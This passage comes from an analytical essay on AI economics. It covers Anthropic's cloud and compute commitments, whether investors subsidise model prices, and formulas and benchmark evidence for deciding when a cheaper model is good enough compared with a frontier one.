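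The last figure is the most complete, and almost all of it is for computing and supporting infrastructure. Anthropic could get out of some of these contracts, but Tully calculates that 70% of his $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. The firmest commitments are minimum payments to three cloud companies, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. It owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

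The agreements with SpaceXAI are much easier to cancel. They could cost as much as $120.5 billion by 2029, but after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. At the expected full rate of $3.1 billion a month, those 90 days would cost a little over $9 billion. Adding the whole $120.5 billion to the firm commitments therefore overstates how much Anthropic must pay if its sales fall short of expectations.

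The timing of the payments matters more than the total. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its October rate of $81 billion a year, these payments would take 87 cents of every dollar, compared with the 48 cents that computing took in the second quarter. Revenue would have to grow roughly 80%, to about $147 billion, to bring that back to 48 cents. This comparison is rough, because payments due in a year are not the same as that year's expenses, but it shows that Anthropic has already committed itself to growing.

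Later payments depend on much more growth. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months, which is well above its present revenue. The remaining $449 billion runs mainly from 2031 to 2045.

Its customers have committed to far less. Many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

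According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand falls short. The $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale, gives it further protection.

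These contracts also explain how Anthropic could spend so little on equipment despite its large needs. Cloud providers, landlords and lenders buy the chips and buildings, and Anthropic promises to rent them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the example of a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. That company carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Outside companies are paying for this equipment because they expect Anthropic to grow, but much of the money does not appear in Anthropic's accounts as investment. Anthropic's cash flow is positive, but it does not fully reflect how much outside money the company's expansion requires.

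### How far investors subsidised prices

Customers receive a subsidy from investors if they pay less than a product costs, whether "cost" means inference alone or everything the lab spends.

The accounts show no general subsidy for inference, since both labs earn more than they spend on serving users. In the second quarter, all of Anthropic's computing, including research and training, cost 48% of revenue. Serving customers must have cost less than that, so customers paid, on average, more than twice the computing cost of their answers. OpenAI earned $1.74 in 2025 for every dollar it spent on delivering its products, even though most of its users pay nothing.

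Averages can hide large losses on particular customers, especially those who pay a flat rate. Among subscribers, light users cover the cost of heavy ones. Businesses that pay by use provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, or $13.1 billion.

Suppose 100 people each pay a lab $200 a month for a plan. Ninety of them cost $50 each to serve, while ten run agents all day and cost $1,000 each. The lab collects $20,000 and spends $14,500. If the ten heavy users double their consumption, the lab's costs rise to $24,500 and the plan loses money, even though the other ninety customers still pay four times what they cost to serve.

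This is why the price rises and usage limits of 2026 are weak evidence that AI as a whole was sold below cost. A lab in this position would want to limit its heaviest users even if the rest of its business were very profitable. Those users had been paying less than they cost to serve, and they are the people most likely to complain in public when that ends. But light users on the same plan had been covering much of the difference, and investors covered only the rest.

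Prices for metered use were meanwhile falling. Anthropic reported that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher for the same usage. Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's renewed growth partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and public shareholders were expected to force prices up, but competition evidently had a stronger effect on prices in those months.

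If "cost" means everything a lab spends, including research on future models, Anthropic would have had to charge about 3% more in the third quarter to cover its operating costs, and OpenAI 135% more, assuming no customers left. Real increases would have to be larger because some customers would leave, although a lab could also close the gap by spending less on research.

The usual premise that investors hold down the price of frontier AI therefore fits OpenAI but barely fits Anthropic's present business. Anthropic's share price and the capacity it has ordered for later years do depend on expectations. Google can fund its models with profits from its other businesses, and several makers of cheaper models depend on investors at least as much as OpenAI does.

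Even OpenAI's shortfall is small compared with the price differences between models. GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much per input token as GPT-6 Luna. If OpenAI raised every price by 135%, Astra's input price would rise from $10 to $23.50 per million tokens and Luna's from 10 cents to 23.5 cents, leaving the ratio unchanged. A customer who chooses Astra when Luna is 99% cheaper probably has a reason that would still apply if both prices rose. The increase would matter more to someone choosing between OpenAI and a rival whose prices had not changed, or between a frontier model and having a person do the work.

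## How to tell when a cheaper model is good enough

A customer who pays a hundred times as much per token for Astra as for Luna is usually paying to avoid mistakes. Whether that makes sense depends on the task, and a short formula gives the net value of having a model do it once:

net value = (1 − e) × V − e × D − C

Here e is the model's error rate, V is what a correct output is worth, D is the damage a wrong output does, and C is what the model costs to run. A model passes the buyer's value test if its net value is above zero. Among the models that pass, the buyer should choose the one with the highest net value.

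### What a mistake has to cost

Turning a wrong output into a correct one gains the buyer V and avoids D. The sum, V + D, is the *price of error*, the most a user would pay to avoid one wrong output. The dearer model is the better buy when

V + D > difference in cost ÷ difference in error rates

The right-hand side is the *break-even price of error*. Suppose a cheaper model costs $0.02 per task and gets 8% of tasks wrong, while a frontier model costs $0.30 and gets 3% wrong. Over 100 tasks, the frontier model costs $28 more and makes five fewer mistakes, so the buyer pays $5.60 for each mistake avoided. The table shows the net value per task if a correct output is worth $1.

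| Damage from a wrong output | Cheaper model | Frontier model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.74 | $0.61 | Cheaper |
| $8 | $0.26 | $0.43 | Frontier |
| $20 | −$0.70 | $0.07 | Frontier |
| $30 | −$1.50 | −$0.23 | Neither |

If a mistake does $2 of damage, both models are worth more than they cost, and the cheaper one is better. At $20, only the frontier model is worth more than it costs, so a strict value test would rule out the cheap model, the reverse of what someone arguing against frontier systems would expect. The test would rule out the frontier model if a correct output were worth only 25 cents and mistakes did no harm, because the cheap model would then net 21 cents per task and the frontier model would lose about 6 cents.

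The break-even depends on the difference between the two models' prices in dollars, not on their ratio, so it would change if labs charged their full costs. If both models in the example rose in price by the 135% that OpenAI would need, the difference would grow from 28 cents to 66, and the break-even price of error would rise from $5.60 to about $13.20. Buyers whose mistakes cost between those two amounts would have a new reason to switch to the cheaper model, and everyone else's choice would stay the same. Falling prices have the opposite effect, so if both models halved in price, the frontier model would become the better buy for more tasks.

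In practice, the difference in error rates is the hardest number to measure. On 50 trial tasks, the cheap model in the example would make about four mistakes and the frontier model one or two, a gap that could easily arise by chance. By the usual statistical standard, a buyer would need to try roughly 320 tasks on each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Many firms that declare a cheaper model good enough after a short trial have probably ruled out only a very large difference.

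### Measured break-evens

In mid-2025, researchers applied this kind of calculation to 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. They compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with three ordinary models prompted to think step by step. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. On group averages, the reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than about 20 cents, although the paper's abstract gives a threshold of one cent.

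Twenty cents pays for five minutes of work at $2.40 an hour. The researchers concluded that people automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than running the model. Waiting time weakens this conclusion. When the researchers valued each minute a user waited at up to $5, reasoning models were the better choice only if a mistake cost more than about $10. At $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $100.

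Their advice is also broader than their experiment supports. The experiment used only MATH, a benchmark whose public questions the models may have trained on, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. The more capable models did not always have high token prices. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cost the same per token as its non-reasoning GPT-4.1, and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight reasoning model priced at 22 cents per million input tokens, was one of the three models that did best across most combinations of error and waiting costs. The experiment is good evidence that longer reasoning was worth paying for on hard maths, but much weaker evidence for buying a frontier lab's top model.

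The cost of running a model is not always negligible now that agents do much of the work. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task. If one model costs $5 more per task than another but has an error rate five percentage points lower, it saves money only if the average error costs more than $100.

For small tasks, it is still low. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on tasks like those that people do for pay in online experiments. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 82.5%, at an average cost of less than 25 cents a task, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite managed 78% for 3 cents. The break-even is therefore at most

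($0.25 − $0.03) ÷ (0.825 − 0.78) ≈ $4.90

A mistake that wastes ten minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour costs slightly more than that.

Sometimes the more expensive model is no more accurate, and then it isn't worth paying for, however costly mistakes are. Gupta and Li (2026), in *When is a better LLM worth paying for?*, had models fill in missing entries in a hiring dataset, then used the completed data to predict candidates' programming scores. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $3.16 for the whole dataset and Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.42, but the predictions were equally good. Improving the prompt helped more than switching to a better model. Rewriting it for the cheapest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, raised the cost from 18 to 19 cents and gave an improvement about two thirds as large as the gap between the worst set-up and the best.

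A job can also need more accuracy at some stages than at others. Gupta and Li fitted their prediction formula by repeated small corrections, and rough data was enough to point the early corrections in the right direction. Their method started with data from Nano and moved to better data only as the corrections became finer. It cost about $72, compared with $240 for using the best data throughout, and was similarly accurate.

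### The cost of a correct answer

The break-even rule assumes one attempt per task. A buyer who can recognise a wrong answer may prefer to try again, and the relevant figure is then what it costs to get one correct answer. Erol and colleagues call this the *cost-of-pass*:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is 25 cents. A model that costs 40 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 50 cents, twice as much, so the weaker model is the better buy by this measure.

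If a model never answers a question correctly, its cost-of-pass for that question is infinite. Erol and colleagues then used the cost of their human expert, whom they assumed to be always right. For other questions, they used the model or the expert, whichever was cheaper. They estimated the expert's fee from typical pay and solving times. The table gives the resulting average cost per question for four models on two-digit addition, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2024 (a mathematics contest for strong school students).

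| Task | Llama-3.1-8B (lightweight) | Llama-3.1-405B (large) | o1 (reasoning) | o3-mini (reasoning) | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.019 | $0.0011 | $0.02 |
| GPQA Diamond | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 | $8.18 | $58 |
| AIME 2024 | $15.33 | $8.67 | $2.85 | $2.03 | $20 |

Lightweight models were easily the best choice for addition, where nearly every model was almost always right. Reasoning models were the best choice by a wide margin on AIME, where most of the money went to the expert. The contest has 30 questions and o3-mini cost about 2 cents per attempt, so its average of $2.03 per question is consistent with the expert having to answer three questions at $20 each. The lightweight Llama's average of $15.33 corresponds to the expert answering 23 questions. An attempt with o1 cost more than 2,000 times as much as one with that Llama, but using o1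 lowered the average bill by over $12 per question.

Erol and colleagues say large models have the advantage on knowledge-based tasks, but the two cheapest options on GPQA were reasoning models. One of them, o3-mini, was also much cheaper per token than o1 or the large Claude and GPT models in the comparison. On 16 customer-service tasks, the average cost varied little by type of model, at $1.22 with GPT-4o, $1.27 with o3-mini and $1.29 with the lightweight GPT-4o mini.

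In these comparisons, a question the model cannot answer goes to the expert, so each failure costs the expert's fee. A buyer with access to cheap skilled labour can therefore tolerate a weaker model. When the researchers substituted Indian pay rates, the AIME expert's fee fell from $20 to $4.55 and the results shifted slightly in favour of lightweight models.

The researchers who ran the MATH experiment object that cost-of-pass wrongly treats retries on the same question as independent. Suppose two models each score 50% on a benchmark. One has an even chance on every question, so a few retries will usually produce a correct answer. The other always gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong, so retries are useless. If both models cost the same to run, dividing average cost by average score gives them the same cost-of-pass.

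This is a strong objection to calculations that pool all the questions, such as one of the two measures in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which compares open-weight and closed models on an economics exam. It is weaker against Erol and colleagues, who calculated a separate success rate for each question from eight runs per model. In their method, questions that a model always gets wrong go to the expert. But eight runs give only a rough estimate, and a question that a model solves once in 50 attempts will usually look impossible.

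A more serious weakness of cost-of-pass is that random guessing can score well on it. Erol and colleagues set up the lightweight Llama to pick random letters on GPQA's multiple-choice questions. It got about a quarter of them right for almost no money, so its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, far below any competent model's. Its guesses are useless because somebody still has to work out which ones are correct.

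### The cost of checking

Checking costs money on every attempt, including the failed ones. In the earlier example, the weaker model won by 25 cents to 50. If each attempt also needs a check that costs 50 cents, the result reverses:

- weaker model: ($0.05 + $0.50) ÷ 0.2 = $2.75
- stronger model: ($0.40 + $0.50) ÷ 0.8 ≈ $1.13

The weaker model keeps its advantage only if a check costs less than about 7 cents, or eight seconds of a worker's time at $30 an hour. Cheap models with low success rates therefore suit tasks that a computer can check almost for free, such as code with a complete set of tests.

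Checking a model's professional work can cost far more than running the model. *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), tested models on 220 tasks that experienced professionals had drawn from their own work. A professional took almost seven hours on average to do a task, at a cost of $361, and reviewing a model's attempt cost $86. The researchers estimated what would happen if a professional reviewed one attempt and redid the task whenever the model's version was no better than a human's.

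| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $0.07 | $0.76 |
| Share of attempts better than the human's | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Total cost with review and redoing | about $402 | about $307 |

GPT-4o was over ten times cheaper to run than GPT-5, but using it cost $41 more than leaving the task to the professional, while using GPT-5 saved $54. Spending an extra 69 cents on the model therefore reduced the total by about $95. This is a clear case of a pattern that *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes, where a set-up that is cheaper per run raises total spending by causing more rework.

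The estimate is strict on both models because it counts an attempt as rejected even if it equals the human's or falls only slightly short. When other professionals re-examined GPT-5's losing attempts, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human version. But the estimate is generous in assuming that reviewers catch every mistake. The professionals judged about 3% of the losing attempts catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis, and Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of such mistakes out of the calculation. Both models are now old, so the figures are more useful for showing how review affects the choice than for choosing a model today.

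How much checking a model needs depends on how often it errs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a rule for a person who looks for errors until further looking is no longer worth the time. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and one that slips through costs ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if the model's error rate is above

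5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

Above that rate, the ideal checking time is five minutes multiplied by the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by 0.85%. A model that errs 8% of the time needs about 11.2 minutes of checking per task, and one that errs 3% of the time needs 6.3. Repairs also take half a minute longer on average with the weaker model. The better model therefore saves 5.4 minutes, worth $2.70 at $30 an hour, compared with its extra cost of 28 cents in the example at the start of this section. The same number of errors go uncaught with either model, because the person spends longer checking the weaker one's work. A better model makes supervised work faster, but it makes the work more accurate only once it is reliable enough to leave unchecked.

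Showing that a model is that reliable takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that it errs less than 0.85% of the time, a firm would have to check 352 outputs and find no mistakes. Guessing the error rate instead is risky. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when told the true rate, but when told that only 3% were wrong, it checked much less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs.

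In the same experiment, a cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted 140 briefs without a single mistake of its own, so it was good enough for this narrow task. Having a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the review found nothing to correct. A cautious buyer who paid for a review every time would have spent more on reviews than Haiku saved.

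Automatically checking an agent's work is not cheap either. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that checking a coding agent at every step cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much as leaving it unchecked when a small local model did the checking, and 3.0 to 3.9 times as much when the agent's own model did it. It may be better to check only the doubtful outputs, which requires a tool that flags them. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, people had to review every output from a tool that gave no sign of its confidence. Requiring citations and a stated confidence level cut the share of outputs needing review to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. A cheap model that flags its doubtful outputs may therefore cost less overall than a slightly more accurate one that does not.

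As models get cheaper, checking their work makes up more of the total cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this creates pressure to skip checking, since the cost of producing work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it. A firm that skips checking would see a lower AI bill straight away and discover the errors later, so its accounts could make a cheap model look good enough when it isn't.

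### Errors over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, and nothing ever corrects an error, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Over 50 steps, small differences become large ones:

- 99% per step: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%
- 99.8% per step: 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 90%

Suppose the less reliable model costs 1 cent a step and the more reliable one costs 10 cents. A 50-step job then costs 50 cents with the first and $5 with the second, and their success rates differ by 30 percentage points. The break-even price of error is $15, which is the extra $4.50 divided by 0.30. For anyone who would lose more than that from a failed job, the more reliable model is worth ten times the price, even though it is only 0.8 percentage points better at each step.

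Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this reasoning to argue that short tests understate the value of better models. By their formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a job of about 69 steps, while one with 99.8% accuracy has the same chance at about 346. They tested models of different sizes by giving each a list of words paired with numbers. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total correct for more turns. A buyer who tested only single steps would have seen no reason to pay for the larger model.

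Models made more mistakes once the text they were reading included their earlier errors. Letting them reason before answering fixed this, but making them larger did not. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably complete even four additions in one turn when it had to answer immediately, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, completed over 100. A buyer with long tasks may therefore gain more from a cheap reasoning model than from a larger model that answers immediately.

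The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that agents never recover from a mistake, but real agents often violate both assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent running on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The agent often recovered, so the formula would have been too pessimistic, but one failure made further failure more likely.

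Researchers disagree about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that the risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that completes three-hour tasks half the time would then complete one-hour tasks about 80% of the time. By 2026 he had concluded that the risk probably falls during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found the reverse, with accuracy per step dropping from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows why success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, so the risk appears to fall even if it is constant within each task.

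A buyer cannot safely predict success on long jobs from a test on short ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Raising that rate to the fourth power gives an expected 33% on tasks four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. Across all ten models, the average was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that the same calculation gives. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks.

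## Measured cost and performance across model sizes and prices

A buyer who applies the break-even rule needs each model's cost per task and error rate, and a price list supplies neither.

### Price per token and cost per task

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports how many tokens twelve models used to answer the same 3,076 medical questions, and how much they cost. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, cost about 16 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together. Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion, cost about 57 cents. But the small model used 17.6 million tokens and the large one only 5.2 million, so the totals were $2.78 and $2.96. Although its tokens cost less than a third as much, the small model was only 6% cheaper overall, and it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

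A single upgrade can raise the cost of one kind of task and lower the cost of another. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it cut the price of re-reading cached text by 75%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that a task still cost 20% more than on Fable 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). On web-programming tasks from Ruby on Rails (2026), an open-source project for building websites, Fable 5.1 cost about half as much as Fable 5, at $75 for 63 runs against $146. Both results can be right because the tests use different tasks, so a published cost per task is only a rough guide for a buyer whose work is different.

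### Gains by difficulty in Harbor-Index

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, made one of the broadest comparisons of cost per task. They put 54 existing benchmarks into a common format and ran eight models on 6,627 tasks, including programming, web research and finance. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its instructions and lets it run commands. The computing cost more than $300,000.

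Three of the models were frontier models in early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The other five were cheaper models from the same companies. Shi and colleagues rated each task by how often the models failed it:

difficulty = 1 − average score across all runs

About 22% of tasks fell in the easiest tenth of this scale and 15% in the hardest tenth. In both groups, the frontier models were only slightly better than the cheaper ones. Their lead was largest on tasks with a difficulty between 0.3 and 0.7.

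Part of this pattern follows from the definition. If all eight models average 90% on a task, the three frontier models can lead the other five by at most 16 percentage points, even with perfect scores. If the average is 50%, they can lead by up to 80. The more informative result is that frontier models added little on more than a third of the tasks, either because the cheaper models already succeeded or because nearly all the models failed.

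The cheaper models used more tokens at every level of difficulty. On the easiest tasks, frontier models used 42% as many, partly because weaker models misread instructions, repeated tool calls and rechecked answers that were already right. The cheaper models still cost between a third and half as much per attempt, because their lower token prices outweighed the extra tokens. The gap in cost was widest on fairly hard tasks, at 37 cents per attempt. If the frontier models succeeded ten percentage points more often on those tasks, they would be worth the extra money to anyone who lost more than $3.70 from a failure.

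Shi and colleagues also built a smaller test, Harbor-Index, from the hardest tasks. They kept those on which the three frontier models had succeeded in at most a third of attempts, then had people check them. About a third of the hardest candidates were broken. In one, the automatic checker required exact wording that was not given in the instructions. The final set has 82 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight models not in the larger comparison each attempted every task once in each of two harnesses. The table gives results for seven of these nine models, using the harness in which each model solved more tasks, or the cheaper one if it solved the same number in both.

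| Model | Solved, of 82 | Cost of all 82 attempts | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | $178 | $7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | $269 | $15.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | $74 | $6.73 |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 8 | $52 | $6.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 7 | $33 | $4.71 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | 5 | $18 | $3.60 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro (open-weight) | 2 | $4 | $2.00 |

The cheapest model has the lowest cost per solved task even on this difficult work, but it leaves 80 tasks unsolved. Replacing Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5.5 would cost $145 more and solve 16 more tasks, or about $9 per additional task. Many of these tasks would take a skilled person hours, so GPT-5.5 is probably the better buy for anyone who needs them done. This reasoning doesn't favour Opus 4.8, which cost 50% more than GPT-5.5 and solved fewer tasks.

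With one attempt per task, a difference of one or two tasks means very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also at a disadvantage because the tasks were selected partly based on its failures. The harness affected cost as much as the choice of model did. GLM 5.2 solved seven tasks for $205 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and eight for $52 in a simpler one. Part of the cost difference may come from poor use of cached text when Claude Code accessed the model through an outside host.

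### Short questions

The medical study favours cheaper models more clearly. Four of its twelve models are on the *cost-performance frontier*, meaning that no other model in the study is both cheaper and at least as good. The last column below shows the extra cost per error avoided when switching from the model in the row above.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 questions | Correct answers | Extra cost per error avoided |
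|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.05 | 65.2% | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $0.16 | 77.0% | 0.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.27 | 86.8% | 0.1 cents |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | $1.92 | 88.3% | 11 cents |

Accuracy rises by 22 points between 5 cents and 27 cents per thousand questions, the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but by only 1.5 points more with Qwen 3.7 Plus, which costs seven times as much. At that last step, each error avoided costs about 11 cents, roughly a hundred times more than before. Almost anyone would pay that to avoid a wrong medical answer, so Qwen 3.7 Plus could still be worth its price. A better reason to choose DeepSeek V4 Flash is that the extra 1.5 points may be due to chance, since the margins of error of the four most accurate models overlap on every benchmark in the study.

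Nananukul and Kejriwal warn against concluding that small models are good enough for medicine. Human experts would score 86.5% on the benchmarks with an expert baseline. Of the six smaller models, only DeepSeek V4 Flash reached that level. GPT-OSS 20B fell 9.5 points short and Llama 3.1 8B 21.3 points short. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, so it is small only compared with the larger DeepSeek model. The study also left out the most expensive models. OpenAI's larger entry was GPT-5.6 Luna, from its cheap tier, so the results provide little evidence about whether a hospital should pay for a model like Fable.

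The multiple-choice format also understates the gap between weaker and stronger models. When the researchers removed the answer choices from three of the benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the larger models' lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. The lead grew more for some pairs. With answer choices, GPT-5.6 Luna was about one point more accurate than DeepSeek V4 Flash, and each error it avoided cost roughly 25 cents. Without them, the study's cost figures imply that Luna's lead was about seven points and each avoided error cost about 2 cents. The second comparison is closer to clinical work, because patients do not arrive with a list of possible diagnoses.

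Cheaper models also did well on *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of content moderation. A model reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot and a policy of about 16 to 33 rules, then must list every rule the conversation breaks. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 54.2%, on a scale that gives some credit for nearly correct lists. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored just over 52% at a much lower cost. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the cheapest of the ten general-purpose models tested, scored 49.6%.

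GPT-5.5's small lead depends on leaving refusals out of the scores. GPT-5.5 declined to answer 7.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Kimi K2.6 and 0.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If each refusal counted as a failure, all four models would score roughly 49% to 51%, and a firm that has to moderate every conversation would get almost no improvement for the extra money.

Splitting up the task made more difference than switching models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open-weight model designed for moderation, scored 23.6% when it applied a whole policy at once and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant parts of the policy already sorted for it. GPT-5.5 gained only about one point from the same changes. Judging rules separately takes many more requests, and someone has to sort the policy first, but a firm that has organised its policies could come close to frontier accuracy with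 a much smaller model.

Real chat requests are often easier than these tests. *Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, found that models small enough to run on a personal computer could answer 88.7% of a million real requests. According to extracts in *Small Is Beautiful (Updated 2x)* (2026), success on reasoning problems fell sharply with difficulty, to 32% at the fourth of five levels and 5% at the fifth. Some of the study's best results come from picking the best local model for each question. On four benchmarks, this method scored between 77% and 98%, while GPT-OSS-120B alone scored between 52% and 80%. A buyer who must choose one model in advance should expect results closer to the lower range.

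### Longer work by agents

The evidence favours expensive models more when a task takes many steps. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can make large scientific programs run faster. An agent has to find the slow code and rewrite it without breaking anything or slowing down other parts of the program. The benchmark contains 957 real problems, with an average of 265 speed measurements each. The researchers ran agents on 108 of the problems, using four models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen 3 Coder.

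Sehgal and colleagues gave each agent a score, called its advantage, which compares its speed-up with a human expert's on the same program. Zero means the agent did as well as the expert. Every agent made the programs somewhat faster but scored below zero. When the researchers divided the scores by what the agents cost to run, the higher-priced models ranked highest. The researchers think this is partly because weaker models use more tokens, which can cancel out their lower prices.

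This ranking is weaker evidence than it appears, because dividing a negative score by cost favours more expensive agents. If two agents both score −0.04 but one costs $1 and the other $10, their cost-weighted scores are −0.04 and −0.004, so the more expensive agent ranks higher despite doing no better. Plotting performance against cost avoids this problem, and most of the best set-ups in that plot used Claude Sonnet 4, the most expensive model. But Qwen 3 Coder came second among seven set-ups before any adjustment for cost. The study therefore supports the idea that token use can erase a cheaper model's price advantage on long tasks, but it does not establish that expensive models are better value on those tasks.

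Results vary widely across other agent tests. In a July test by Composite (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed 74% of tasks at a total cost of $1,166, Opus 4.8 completed 73% for $605, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed 63% for $107. The margins of error of all three overlapped, and GLM-5.2 cost about one-ninth as much per completed task as Fable 5. A high price did not guarantee a good result, as GPT-5.6 Sol cost $671 and completed only 18% of tasks.

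Some of these differences come from the task. Four-choice medical questions each need one answer, and the best models already get nearly nine in ten right, so a more expensive model has little room to do better. An agent working on a large program takes many steps, so a weak model's errors and token costs build up. In Harbor-Index, the six lowest-scoring models ran out of time on 37% of attempts, compared with 19% for the top three.

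Difficulty alone does not favour expensive models. SafePyramid was hard for every model, and the best produced a perfectly correct list only about a third of the time, yet more expensive models scored only slightly higher. The task is short, though, as the model reads the policy once and answers once. Extra reasoning improved scores more than switching models did. On the hardest level, raising GPT-5.5 from low to maximum reasoning effort improved its score by 14.5 points, while its overall lead over Kimi K2.6 was less than two points.

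### Websites, tax returns and other paid work

Bloomberg and the testing firm Vals AI had seven American and Chinese models each build a website for a fictional coffee shop from the same instructions. According to results quoted in *Small Is Beautiful (Updated 2x)*, most of the sites worked perfectly apart from occasional design flaws, and the two best came from Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which cost $11.99. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that the analysis that included this test still found the top American systems more capable overall.

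The fourfold difference in cost was larger than the difference in list prices. Composio's *Claude Fable 5 vs Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about 3.3 times Kimi K3's prices of $3 and $15. In Composio's test, Fable 5 cost more than six times as much as Kimi K3.

The website test shows that Kimi was good enough for a small shop, but one project can't show how the models would compare on harder ones. The saving was also only $37, which is less than many developers charge for an hour, so paying one of them for an extra hour to correct Kimi's design would have cost more than choosing Kimi saved.

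Ruby on Rails tested more models on programming, and Kimi again did well. It succeeded in 90% of runs, the same as Fable 5, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 reached 92%. Qwen3.8-27B, with only 27 billion parameters, managed 76%. Fable 5.1, the most capable model, cost $75 to use, while Opus 5 cost $120 for the same work.

The results were very different for professional tax work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets at least 95% of the marking criteria. The table gives pass rates for some of the models.

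| Model | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% |
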